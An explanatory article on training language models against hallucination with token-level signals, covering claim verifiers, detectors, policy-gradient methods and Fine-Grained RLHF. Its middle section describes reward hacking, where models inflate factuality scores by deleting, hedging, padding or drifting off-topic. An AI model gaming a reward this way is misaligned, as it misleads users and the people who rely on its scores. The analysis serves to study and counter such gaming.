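# Token-level hallucination signals as rewards for training factual language models

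## Factuality checks and how reinforcement learning uses them

Large language models often write answers that are mostly right but contain a few false details, which researchers call hallucinations. One family of training methods tries to reduce them by finding the words that state something false and making the model less likely to produce them. These methods use token-level hallucination signals, which are judgments about individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that models read and write. An older, simpler practice gives the whole answer one score. Both approaches need a check that decides what is false and a learning rule that uses that decision to change the model.

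Take a model that answers the question "Who was Marie Curie?" like this:

> Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist who studied radioactivity. She grew up in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891 to study at the Sorbonne. In 1903 she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre Curie and with Henri Becquerel. In 1921 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium and polonium. She died in France in 1934.

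One year is wrong, because Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911. Suppose the answer is 100 tokens long and the false year takes up three of them, which is a realistic proportion. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to financial questions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and found that hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of an answer on average. But they sampled eight answers to each question, and 94.7% of these groups contained at least one answer with a hallucination.

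"False" can mean that a text disagrees with the facts of the world, which is a failure of factuality, or with a document supplied to the model, which is a failure of faithfulness. If the user had pasted in a biography with the misprint "1921", the Curie answer would be faithful but not factual. Li and colleagues train for faithfulness, and one of their tests, ConFiQA, supplies documents that contradict the facts, so a model scores well by following the document over its own knowledge. A higher score on such a test is not evidence that the model has become more factual.

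### Verifiers that check claims against evidence

Local verdicts most often come from a verifier, a system that checks claims against evidence. A claim is a minimal statement that a reader could check on its own. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this approach. It checks units smaller than a sentence because ChatGPT sentences at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

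FActScore works on biographies. A language model first splits the answer into short statements with one piece of information each. A search component then fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a language model reads the passages together with one statement and the question "True or False?". The score of an answer $y$ with the list of claims $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the share of claims that the knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$ supports:

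$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }\mathcal{C}]$$

This quantity is factual precision. The Curie answer might yield 15 claims, such as "Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921". If one claim is unsupported, the answer's precision is 14/15, or 93%.

Min and colleagues report that the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one when they chose the best variant for each model. Both scores are averages, so a wrongly accepted claim can offset a wrongly rejected one. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) compared FActScore with human labels claim by claim on a small set and found it right 77.2% of the time. A method that penalises individual claims depends on this claim-level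 accuracy, because each wrong verdict affects the penalty on particular words.

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE, 2024) moved the check from Wikipedia to the open web. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE splits an answer into individual facts and checks them through Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adds that, after extraction, SAFE rewrites each claim to resolve vague references, so that "She died in France" becomes "Marie Curie died in France", and then drops claims it judges irrelevant. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted too many claims, including "3.2 is a number". It also turned one sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, which gives that sentence extra weight in the score.

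VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of an event or a state with the details needed to identify it. A model extracts claims from the answer one sentence at a time. It also sees up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a language model compares the claim with up to ten search results. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments.

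VeriScore borrows from SAFE a final score that also counts how much an answer tells, since an answer with a single safe claim would have perfect precision. With $S$ supported claims out of $|C|$, and $K$ set to the median number of claims that models produce for that kind of question,

$$P=\frac{S}{|C|},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If $K$ is 20, the Curie answer has $P=0.93$ and $R=0.70$, which gives an F1 of 0.80. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, as its main metric.

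VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in one "unsupported" class, so a reward built on its verdicts would discourage both alike. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The rest were inconclusive, often because no search result mentioned some part of the claim. "1921" would belong in the unsupported class because many pages give 1911, but a true detail about an obscure chemist could also end up there because the search snippets omit it.

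The other difficulty is the time and computation that checking takes. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore makes about 60 model and search calls, and takes around 100 seconds, to check an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. Reinforcement learning scores several answers to every question, so eight answers would need about 480 calls. VeriFastScore instead uses one 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all claims in a single pass, which is 6.6 times faster overall. Its scores for whole answers correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. The two agree less closely on individual claims, where VeriFastScore reproduces 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gives 17.6% the opposite verdict and misses 15%.

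### Detectors and probes

A detector can mark suspect tokens directly, without a list of claims. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TokenHD. To label the training data, the researchers asked four language models to act as critics and quote the erroneous fragments in a large set of answers. They labeled each token 1 if it overlapped a quoted fragment and 0 otherwise. They averaged these labels over repeated critiques and then over critics, giving more weight to critics that agreed better with stronger models on a validation set. They then trained small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to predict the resulting score between 0 and 1 for each token.

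Errors are rare, so a detector could do well in training by never flagging anything. TokenHD counters this by weighting false tokens by the share of tokens that are not false, and the rest by the share that are. In an answer like the Curie one, each of the three false tokens would have a weight of 0.97 and each of the 97 others a weight of 0.03, so both groups would have the same total weight, 2.91.

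On flawed solutions to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the smallest detector reached a token-level F1 score of 63.6 (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found). QwQ-32B, a far larger reasoning model, reached 55.1, and o4-mini, the best of the critics, reached 71.4. The researchers suggest that the same approach could supply dense rewards, which score parts of an answer separately, but they did not train a policy that way. They tested the approach on mathematics, science, finance and code, but not on biographical or encyclopedic claims. When trained on mathematics alone, their 8-billion-parameter detector scored 64.6 on MATH-500 but only 49.4 and 41.3 on two sets of programming tasks. It scored above 70 on both sets once the training data included code, so a detector for wrong dates would probably need training examples with wrong dates.

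An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as the truth of a claim, from a model's internal activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used labelled names, dates and citations to train probes that flag suspect tokens as the model generates text, with almost no extra computation.

### From a claim back to its tokens

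Detectors and probes score tokens directly, but a verifier judges claims, so each claim has to be matched to the words in the answer that it came from. This is difficult because good extraction rewords the answer. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires a claim to make sense in isolation and keep the meaning it had in context. For example, if the answer contains "In 1921 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", the extracted claim is "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921", a string that appears nowhere in the answer.

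Fadeeva and colleagues could not match about 5% of the claims from one model's biographies to the original text, either because the matching model declined to respond or because it returned words that were not in the text. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *MUCH*, consider that rate unacceptable for many uses. They split the answer itself at punctuation marks and common function words, so that every piece keeps its tokens. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses a looser match, in which software ranks the answer's sentences by similarity to the claim, a model confirms that a candidate sentence contains it, and claims that fail five times are dropped. This method traces a claim only to a sentence, which for the Curie answer would still include far more than the year.

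Asking the checker to quote the error as well as judge the claim locates the error more precisely, but the quotation may not match the answer exactly. Only 64% of the fragments that TokenHD's critics returned matched the answer word for word, with individual critics ranging from 27% to 96%. Up to three rounds of correction by another model raised the average to 98%. Li and colleagues search for the quoted text exactly, then search again ignoring formatting, spaces and punctuation. They convert the match to character positions and select the tokens that overlap them. If the checker cannot isolate the error, they mark the whole claim. Asking for the quotation added only 3% to the checking time.

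Even a perfect match does not settle which tokens are wrong. Dentan and colleagues give the example of a false price, "$1,699", which a model may write as four tokens. The correct price might also contain the dollar sign and the comma, so it is unclear whether those tokens count as wrong. They considered any answer arbitrary and labelled claims instead. Obeso and colleagues point out that in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are false. In another example, "1921", only the 2 is wrong.

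Claims also overlap. The words "Nobel Prize in Chemistry" belong to both the true claim that Curie won that prize and the false claim about when she won it. When a token belongs to both a reliable and an unreliable claim, Fadeeva and colleagues leave it unmarked, while Li and colleagues label it an error if it lies in the part they marked as wrong. If the checker fails to isolate the year and marks the entire claim, Li and colleagues' rule penalises the prize along with the date. These conventions therefore affect how local a token-level penalty is as much as the learning rule does.

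### How a verdict changes the model

In reinforcement learning the model in training is called the policy. It assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ to each possible next token $y_t$, given the question $x$ and the tokens written so far, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Training repeats a cycle: sample answers from the policy, score them, and shift the parameters so that better answers become more probable. The policy gradient gives the direction of the shift:

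$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

$J$ is the expected reward. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The advantage $A_t$ sets the size and sign of the step, so a positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

The simplest choice for $A_t$ is the total reward from token $t$ onwards, which is correct on average but very noisy. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes the standard fix, which is to subtract a baseline. As long as the baseline does not depend on which token the policy picks, subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to one. The natural baseline is the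 reward expected at that point, so the advantage measures how much better or worse the actual reward was than expected.

Most methods also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They maximise

$$J(\theta)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

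where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The charge makes it costly to reach a high score through strange text that the original model would hardly ever have written.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adds a limit on each step. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

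$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once the token has become 20% more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) uses this clipping to prevent excessively large updates. PPO estimates the advantages with a second learned model, the value function, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises.

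A value function allows rewards at any token, which suits local verdicts, but a token's reward is not the same as its advantage. If each of the three tokens of "1921" gets a reward of −1, the rewards still to come total −3 for every token before the year and 0 for every token after it. A good value function can place most of the negative advantage on the year, because the expected total drops only when the false digits appear. A poor one leaves some of it on Warsaw and the Sorbonne. Li and colleagues sketch how PPO could use their local verdicts but leave the effect on value learning to future tests.

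Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value function. It samples a group of $K$ answers to the same question, gives each a response-level reward $r_i$, one score for the whole answer, and compares each answer with its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives this same number. Mishra and colleagues prove this formally and describe it as a failure of credit assignment, the task of deciding which tokens deserve the reward or the penalty. GRPO separates good answers from bad ones without distinguishing the good and bad parts within an answer. If all answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

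Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no rewards and no sampling during training. It learns from pairs that consist of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

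where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model. How local the lesson is depends on the pair. Let the rejected answer be the one above and the preferred answer the same text with "1911". The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and everything before the year is identical in both answers, so those terms cancel exactly. If the preferred answer were a completely different biography, hardly anything would cancel, and the comparison would act on nearly every word.

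### One hundred tokens, three of them false

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to the Curie question, and the reward is 1 for an answer without unsupported claims and 0 otherwise. Four answers are clean. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so clean answers get an advantage of +1 and flawed ones get −1. A token-level method might instead assign −1 to the tokens the checker marked and 0 to the rest.

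| Part of the Curie answer | One penalty for the whole answer | Penalty on marked tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens of the false year | −1 each, −3 in total | −1 each, −3 in total |
| 97 other tokens | −1 each, −97 in total | 0 |
| Share of the penalty that falls on the error | 3% | 100% |

The response-level penalty makes the true sentence about Warsaw less likely, with the same weight as the false year. The penalty also grows as the policy improves. Li and colleagues show that if a share $p$ of sampled answers is clean, a flawed answer has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With seven clean answers out of eight, this is about −2.6, and it again applies to all 100 tokens.

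The cruder method works better with many samples than with the small groups used in training. If all eight answers open with the same true sentence, that sentence gets +1 four times and −1 four times, and the effects roughly cancel. Over enough samples, only the words that tend to appear alongside errors lose probability. In a small group, however, chance plays a large part. If the Warsaw detail happens to occur in three flawed answers and one clean one, its advantages sum to −2 even though it is true.

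A finer score for the whole answer does not solve the problem either. Suppose the reward is factual precision and the Curie answer earns 0.93, in a group with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Every token in the answer then gets an advantage of +1.3, so the update makes "1921" more likely.

A token-level penalty avoids both errors if the checker marked the right words. But it lowers the probability of "1921" without indicating that "1911" is correct. The lost probability shifts to whatever else the policy might have written there, which could be the right year, another wrong one, or a sentence that gives no year.

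## How a factuality score can rise without better answers

A checker may accept several replacements for the false year in the Curie answer as readily as the correct year. The table shows possible revisions of the sentence "In 1921 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium and polonium". The counts are for the whole answer, which began with 14 supported claims and one unsupported claim.

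| Outcome | The sentence after training | Supported / unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | In 1911 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium and polonium. | 15 / 0 |
| Deletion | She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium and polonium. | 14 / 0 |
| Vagueness | Early in the twentieth century she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium and polonium. | 15 / 0 |
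| Hedging | In 1911 or 1921 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium and polonium. | 15 / 0, if the checker accepts the "or" |
| Evasion | Her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, for discovering radium and polonium, must have made 1921 the proudest year of her life. | 14 / 0, if the checker skips the year as part of an opinion |
| Padding | In 1921 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium and polonium. Chemistry is a science. The Nobel Prize is an award. | 16 / 1 |
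| Drift | She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium and polonium. Alfred Nobel invented dynamite. He was Swedish. | 16 / 0 |

Every row except padding can reach 100% precision, but the reader learns when Curie won the prize only from the correction. Correction and vagueness even produce the same counts.

A model can raise its factuality score by avoidance, which means deleting claims, making them vague or hedging them instead of getting them right. It can also dilute its errors by padding and drift, which add true statements that do not address the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) calls these statements filler claims. All of these can be reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason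 for Factuality*, give an example of drift. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. They also imagine the extreme case, a model that recites the same accurate Wikipedia article whatever the question.

Hedging is hard to penalize because some of it reflects real uncertainty. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, multiplies the reward by $\exp(-c\cdot\max(0,\,n_{\text{amb}}-n_{\text{free}}))$, where $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of hedged phrases such as "X or Y", $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that grows with the length of the caption, and $c$ sets the severity of the penalty. A caption can therefore include an occasional "or" without penalty, but it loses much of its reward if it has many.

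### When it pays to make a claim

Suppose a true claim earns $a$, a false one costs $b$, and silence earns 0. If the policy's claim is true with probability $p$, stating it is better than silence when

$$ap-b(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Under the common scheme of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above one half. *TIAR* (2026) derives this threshold and notes that it is the same however hard the question is.

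The scheme that penalises marked tokens and gives everything else 0 has $a=0$, so its threshold is 1. Giving the year adds no reward even when the policy is sure to get it right, and leaving it out yields a higher expected reward when there is any chance of error. Under such a reward, dates stay in the answer mainly because of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Accuracy tests have the opposite defect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This makes $b=0$ and the threshold 0, so a guess is always worth making. They propose adding a confidence target $t$ to each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while a right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. Substituting $a=1$ and $b=t/(1-t)$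 into the formula gives a threshold of $t$. Penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the penalty is an old idea. They add that the question should state the scoring rule, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and hold back when errors have serious consequences. If the training reward uses a fixed, unstated $b$, the model learns a single level of caution for every situation.

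The formula also assumes that the checker is right. If a verifier confirms only a share $s$ of true claims and marks the rest unsupported, along with all false ones, the threshold rises to

$$p>\frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With equal stakes and $s=0.8$, stating a claim raises the expected reward only if the policy's confidence in it exceeds 62.5%. If the search confirms fewer than half of the true claims about an obscure chemist, the threshold exceeds 1, and omitting a true claim gives a higher expected reward even at 100% confidence.

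These thresholds describe the best policy under each reward, but training may not find it. According to *KARL* (2026), rewards that distinguish only right from wrong answers suppress abstention entirely, while the scheme of +1, 0 and −1 can lead the model to abstain on every question early in training. Once every response in a GRPO group is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) also analyzes such training dynamics, as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

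Small changes in the reward can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model almost never abstained from multiple-choice medical questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, and always abstained when it was +0.3. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the +0.3 reward abstained on 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions, however, the same training did not reduce hallucination, mainly because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. Long answers probably don't have this problem, because they can omit a fact by chance. Among eight biographies of Curie, one or two may well omit the year of the chemistry prize, and training can then reinforce that omission.

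### Precision sets its own threshold

A reward based on factual precision has no fixed $a$ and $b$. If an answer has $F$ supported claims out of $T$, a further claim that is true with probability $p$ raises the expected precision when

$$\frac{F+p}{T+1}>\frac{F}{T},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{F}{T}.$$

Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim's probability of being correct is higher than the answer's current precision. The Curie answer has a precision of 14/15, so a new claim would have to be more than about 93% likely to be correct. This threshold rises as the answer becomes more precise.

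Suppose a policy can make three claims, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 of being true. The first claim alone has an expected precision of 0.99. Adding the second lowers this to 0.945, and adding the third lowers it to 0.83, so the best answer under precision contains only the first claim. If the reward is instead +1 for each true claim and −1 for each false one, the expected totals are 0.98, 1.78 and 1.98, so the best answer includes all three. Amatya and colleagues saw an extreme case of high precision with short answers when they trained the same model with five factuality methods. The method with the highest precision on biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer.

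The same inequality means that padding an answer with claims certain to be true raises any precision below 100%. Five trivial truths lift the Curie answer from 14/15 to 19/20, or 95%, even though the error "1921" is still in it. A precision reward therefore favours cutting claims that are less certain than the average and adding claims that are more certain. Whether a policy learns to cut or to pad may depend on the reward's other terms, such as a bonus for detail.

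### When silence is right

Some omissions improve an answer. If the policy can't reliably give the year Curie won the prize, a biography is better without the year than with a guess. Kalai and colleagues cite an OpenAI ranking that places a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. They add that the harm from an error depends on the setting, and that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

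Vagueness can be right for the same reason. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) argues that withholding a whole biography because of one doubtful detail is excessive, and has the model give less specific information where it is unsure. If the model is unsure of an exact date, "early in the twentieth century" is the best answer available. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) also looks for the most precise wording the evidence supports, but warns that the technique could make weak systems look trustworthy "through vagueness alone".

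An omission is therefore a loss only if the model could reliably have given the omitted fact. One could test this by asking the model several times, before training, when Curie won the chemistry prize. If nine out of ten answers are 1911, training that removes the year has suppressed knowledge. If the answers scatter over two decades, removing the year is sensible. But even sensible abstention can remove correct answers. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and correct answers in all four models.

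### Three results with similar precision

Suppose a model's answer contains 20 supported and 10 unsupported claims before training. Training could lead the model to delete eight of the unsupported claims, correct eight of them, or shorten the answer to about a third of its length. $F_1@K$ combines precision with the number of supported claims, counted up to a target of $K$.

| Measure | Before | Deletion | Correction | Shortening |
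|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 20 | 20 | 28 | 10 |
| Unsupported claims | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Precision | 67% | 91% | 93% | 91% |
| $F_1@K$ with $K=30$ | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| $F_1@K$ with $K=10$ | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| +1 per supported, −1 per unsupported claim | 10 | 18 | 26 | 9 |
| −1 per unsupported claim only | −10 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Precision hardly distinguishes the three results, and shortening scores best under a pure penalty. $F_1@K$ separates them clearly when $K$ is 30 but gives deletion and shortening the same score when $K$ is 10, so readers need to know how the evaluators chose $K$. With equal credit and penalty, the shortened answer scores slightly below the untrained one. The two raw counts show these differences directly.

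But even the counts can mislead. A policy could delete eight false claims and add eight facts about Alfred Nobel, or it could replace eight false dates with the correct centuries. Either answer would have 28 supported and 2 unsupported claims, and all its numbers would match the correction column.

### Trivial and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *CORE*, that padding can greatly raise a factuality score. They wrote a few sample biographies made of obvious facts and others that repeated easy facts, used a model to generate many more in each style, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-2 on the results. Mistral's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%, which rose to 83.0% after training on obvious facts and 78.0% after training on repetition. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% after training on obvious facts. The researchers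 trained these models to game the score, so the experiment shows a weakness in the measure but not whether ordinary factuality training would exploit it.

Their remedy, Core, selects claims before the verifier sees them. It starts from a list $H$ of statements that hold for almost anyone with a biography, such as "this person exists", and weights each claim $c$ by how surprising it remains given the closest of them:

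$$w(c)=\min_{h\in H}\big(-\log P(c\mid h)\big).$$

Core gives "Marie Curie was a person" a weight near zero and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" a high one. It then removes repetitions by selecting claims so that none follows from another and their total weight is as large as possible. With Core, ordinary Mistral biographies scored 49.6%, obvious ones 36.2% and repetitive ones 21.9%, while the score for GPT-2's obvious facts fell below 1%.

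Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core does not cover every trick. A vague date such as "early in the twentieth century" is not trivial, so it would probably pass. Facts about immigration law in an answer about Leon Wildes are informative and distinct, so only a separate relevance check, which Core can include, would remove them. Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore, like FActScore, credits supported claims even when they are repeated or irrelevant.

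### Tests for a reported gain

A gain in factuality is more convincing if it survives the following checks.

- The supported and unsupported claims per answer, before and after training. Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts together with the rate of abstention, which would expose deletion and shortening but not vagueness or padding.
- The relevance of the supported claims. A language model can filter out those that do not address the question. When Amatya and colleagues checked such a filter by hand, it was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so filtered scores tend to be too low. A filter also cannot notice what is missing. For that, *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) derives questions from source texts and compares the model's answers with those in the sources, and *Beyond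 Precision* (2026) weights reference facts by relevance and salience. Omitting Curie's chemistry prize would then cost more than omitting her street address.
- Preference against the untrained model. Chen and colleagues have a language model judge whether the trained model's answer is better than the original model's. This can reveal an answer that has become thin or evasive, but they also note that such judges assess factuality poorly, so a judge may prefer a detailed answer with errors. They include the comparison in the reward as well, which makes it weaker as independent evidence.
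- A verifier that training did not use. Chen and colleagues trained with their own faster implementation of VeriScore and evaluated with the original, which they call partial evidence against overfitting to one judge. Both versions extract claims and search for evidence in much the same way, so wording that slips past one may slip past the other.
- Human checks of accepted and rejected claims. Two of the researchers on Amatya and colleagues' team independently labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted and 65% of those it had rejected. A fall in unsupported claims can therefore mean partly that the model has stopped stating truths that the verifier failed to confirm.

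## Early dense rewards in Fine-Grained RLHF and RLFH

Dense rewards for factuality began with people marking errors by hand. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare whole answers and the policy gets one score per answer. For Fine-Grained RLHF, introduced in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators highlight the faulty parts of a model's answers, trained reward models to find such parts, and rewarded the policy piece by piece. A year later, RLFH (Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination) replaced the annotators with the policy itself, which split its own answers into claims and checked them. Both methods used models with at most 8 billion parameters, all released before 2025, so their results are evidence of how such rewards work, not of how accurate models are today.

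### Three error types, marked by people

Wu and colleagues took their questions from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", for example, has two right answers, because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year. The policy received each question with Wikipedia passages that contained the answer. The annotators judged facts by those passages alone, so the method trained the policy to be faithful to the supplied text.

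The researchers first fine-tuned the policy, the 770-million-parameter T5-large, on 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen annotators read its answers to other questions and highlighted each error as narrowly as they could. They also noted which sentences in the passages the answer should have used.

| Error type | Unit of text | Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
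| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% of units | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% of units | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% of answers | 70.9% of pairs |

The agreement figures come from 300 answers that two people annotated separately. They rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore labeled whole sentences instead of words, marking a sentence wrong if any part of it was. In the Curie answer, an annotator might highlight only "1921", but the label would also cover the prize and the discovery.

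The reward models are versions of Longformer, a language model that takes long inputs but does not generate text. The factuality model takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, with a separator token before each sentence of the answer. At each separator, a small classifier predicts whether the sentence that follows contains an error. The reward is −1 if it predicts an error and +1 if it does not. The relevance model works the same way on smaller units, but without the passages as input. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score, and is trained on pairs of answers that cover different amounts of the needed information.

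Wu and colleagues inspected 20 sentences that the factuality model had misclassified and found that many rephrased a passage instead of copying it. A policy trained on this model's predictions would have an incentive to copy.

### Weighted rewards at the end of each segment

PPO receives the scores at the last token of each segment. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t=\sum_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}[t=T_{k,j}]\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

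$R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, $T_{k,j}$ is the position of that segment's last token, and $w_k$ is the model's weight. The final term is the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

The Curie answer has five sentences and no commas or semicolons, so each sentence is one unit for both relevance and factuality. If the reward models are correct, each true sentence receives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the sentence about 1921 receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The −0.2 comes after "polonium", a dozen words after the false year, so PPO's value function still has to learn where the error began.

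These values also favour long answers, unlike a penalty-only reward. A relevant sentence gains 0.8 if it is true and loses 0.2 if it is false, so adding it raises the expected reward when it is more than 20% likely to be true. Even a true but irrelevant sentence, such as "Alfred Nobel invented dynamite", adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. It would lower the reward only if commas split it into two irrelevant parts, which would raise the penalty to 0.6.

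### Results on question answering

Wu and colleagues compared their policy with the starting model, a model fine-tuned on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions, and a policy trained with ordinary RLHF on preferences from the same annotators. The scores below are for 948 test questions, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Units without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
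|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Fine-tuned on all written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

The scores come from the same reward models used to train the fine-grained policy, so we can't tell from them whether the policy learned to exploit the reward models' mistakes. The human evaluation is better evidence. On 200 test questions, annotators found fewer factual errors in the fine-grained policy's answers than in any other tested model's. They judged its answers more complete than ordinary RLHF's in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Its lead in overall quality was smaller, at 30.5% to 24.5%.

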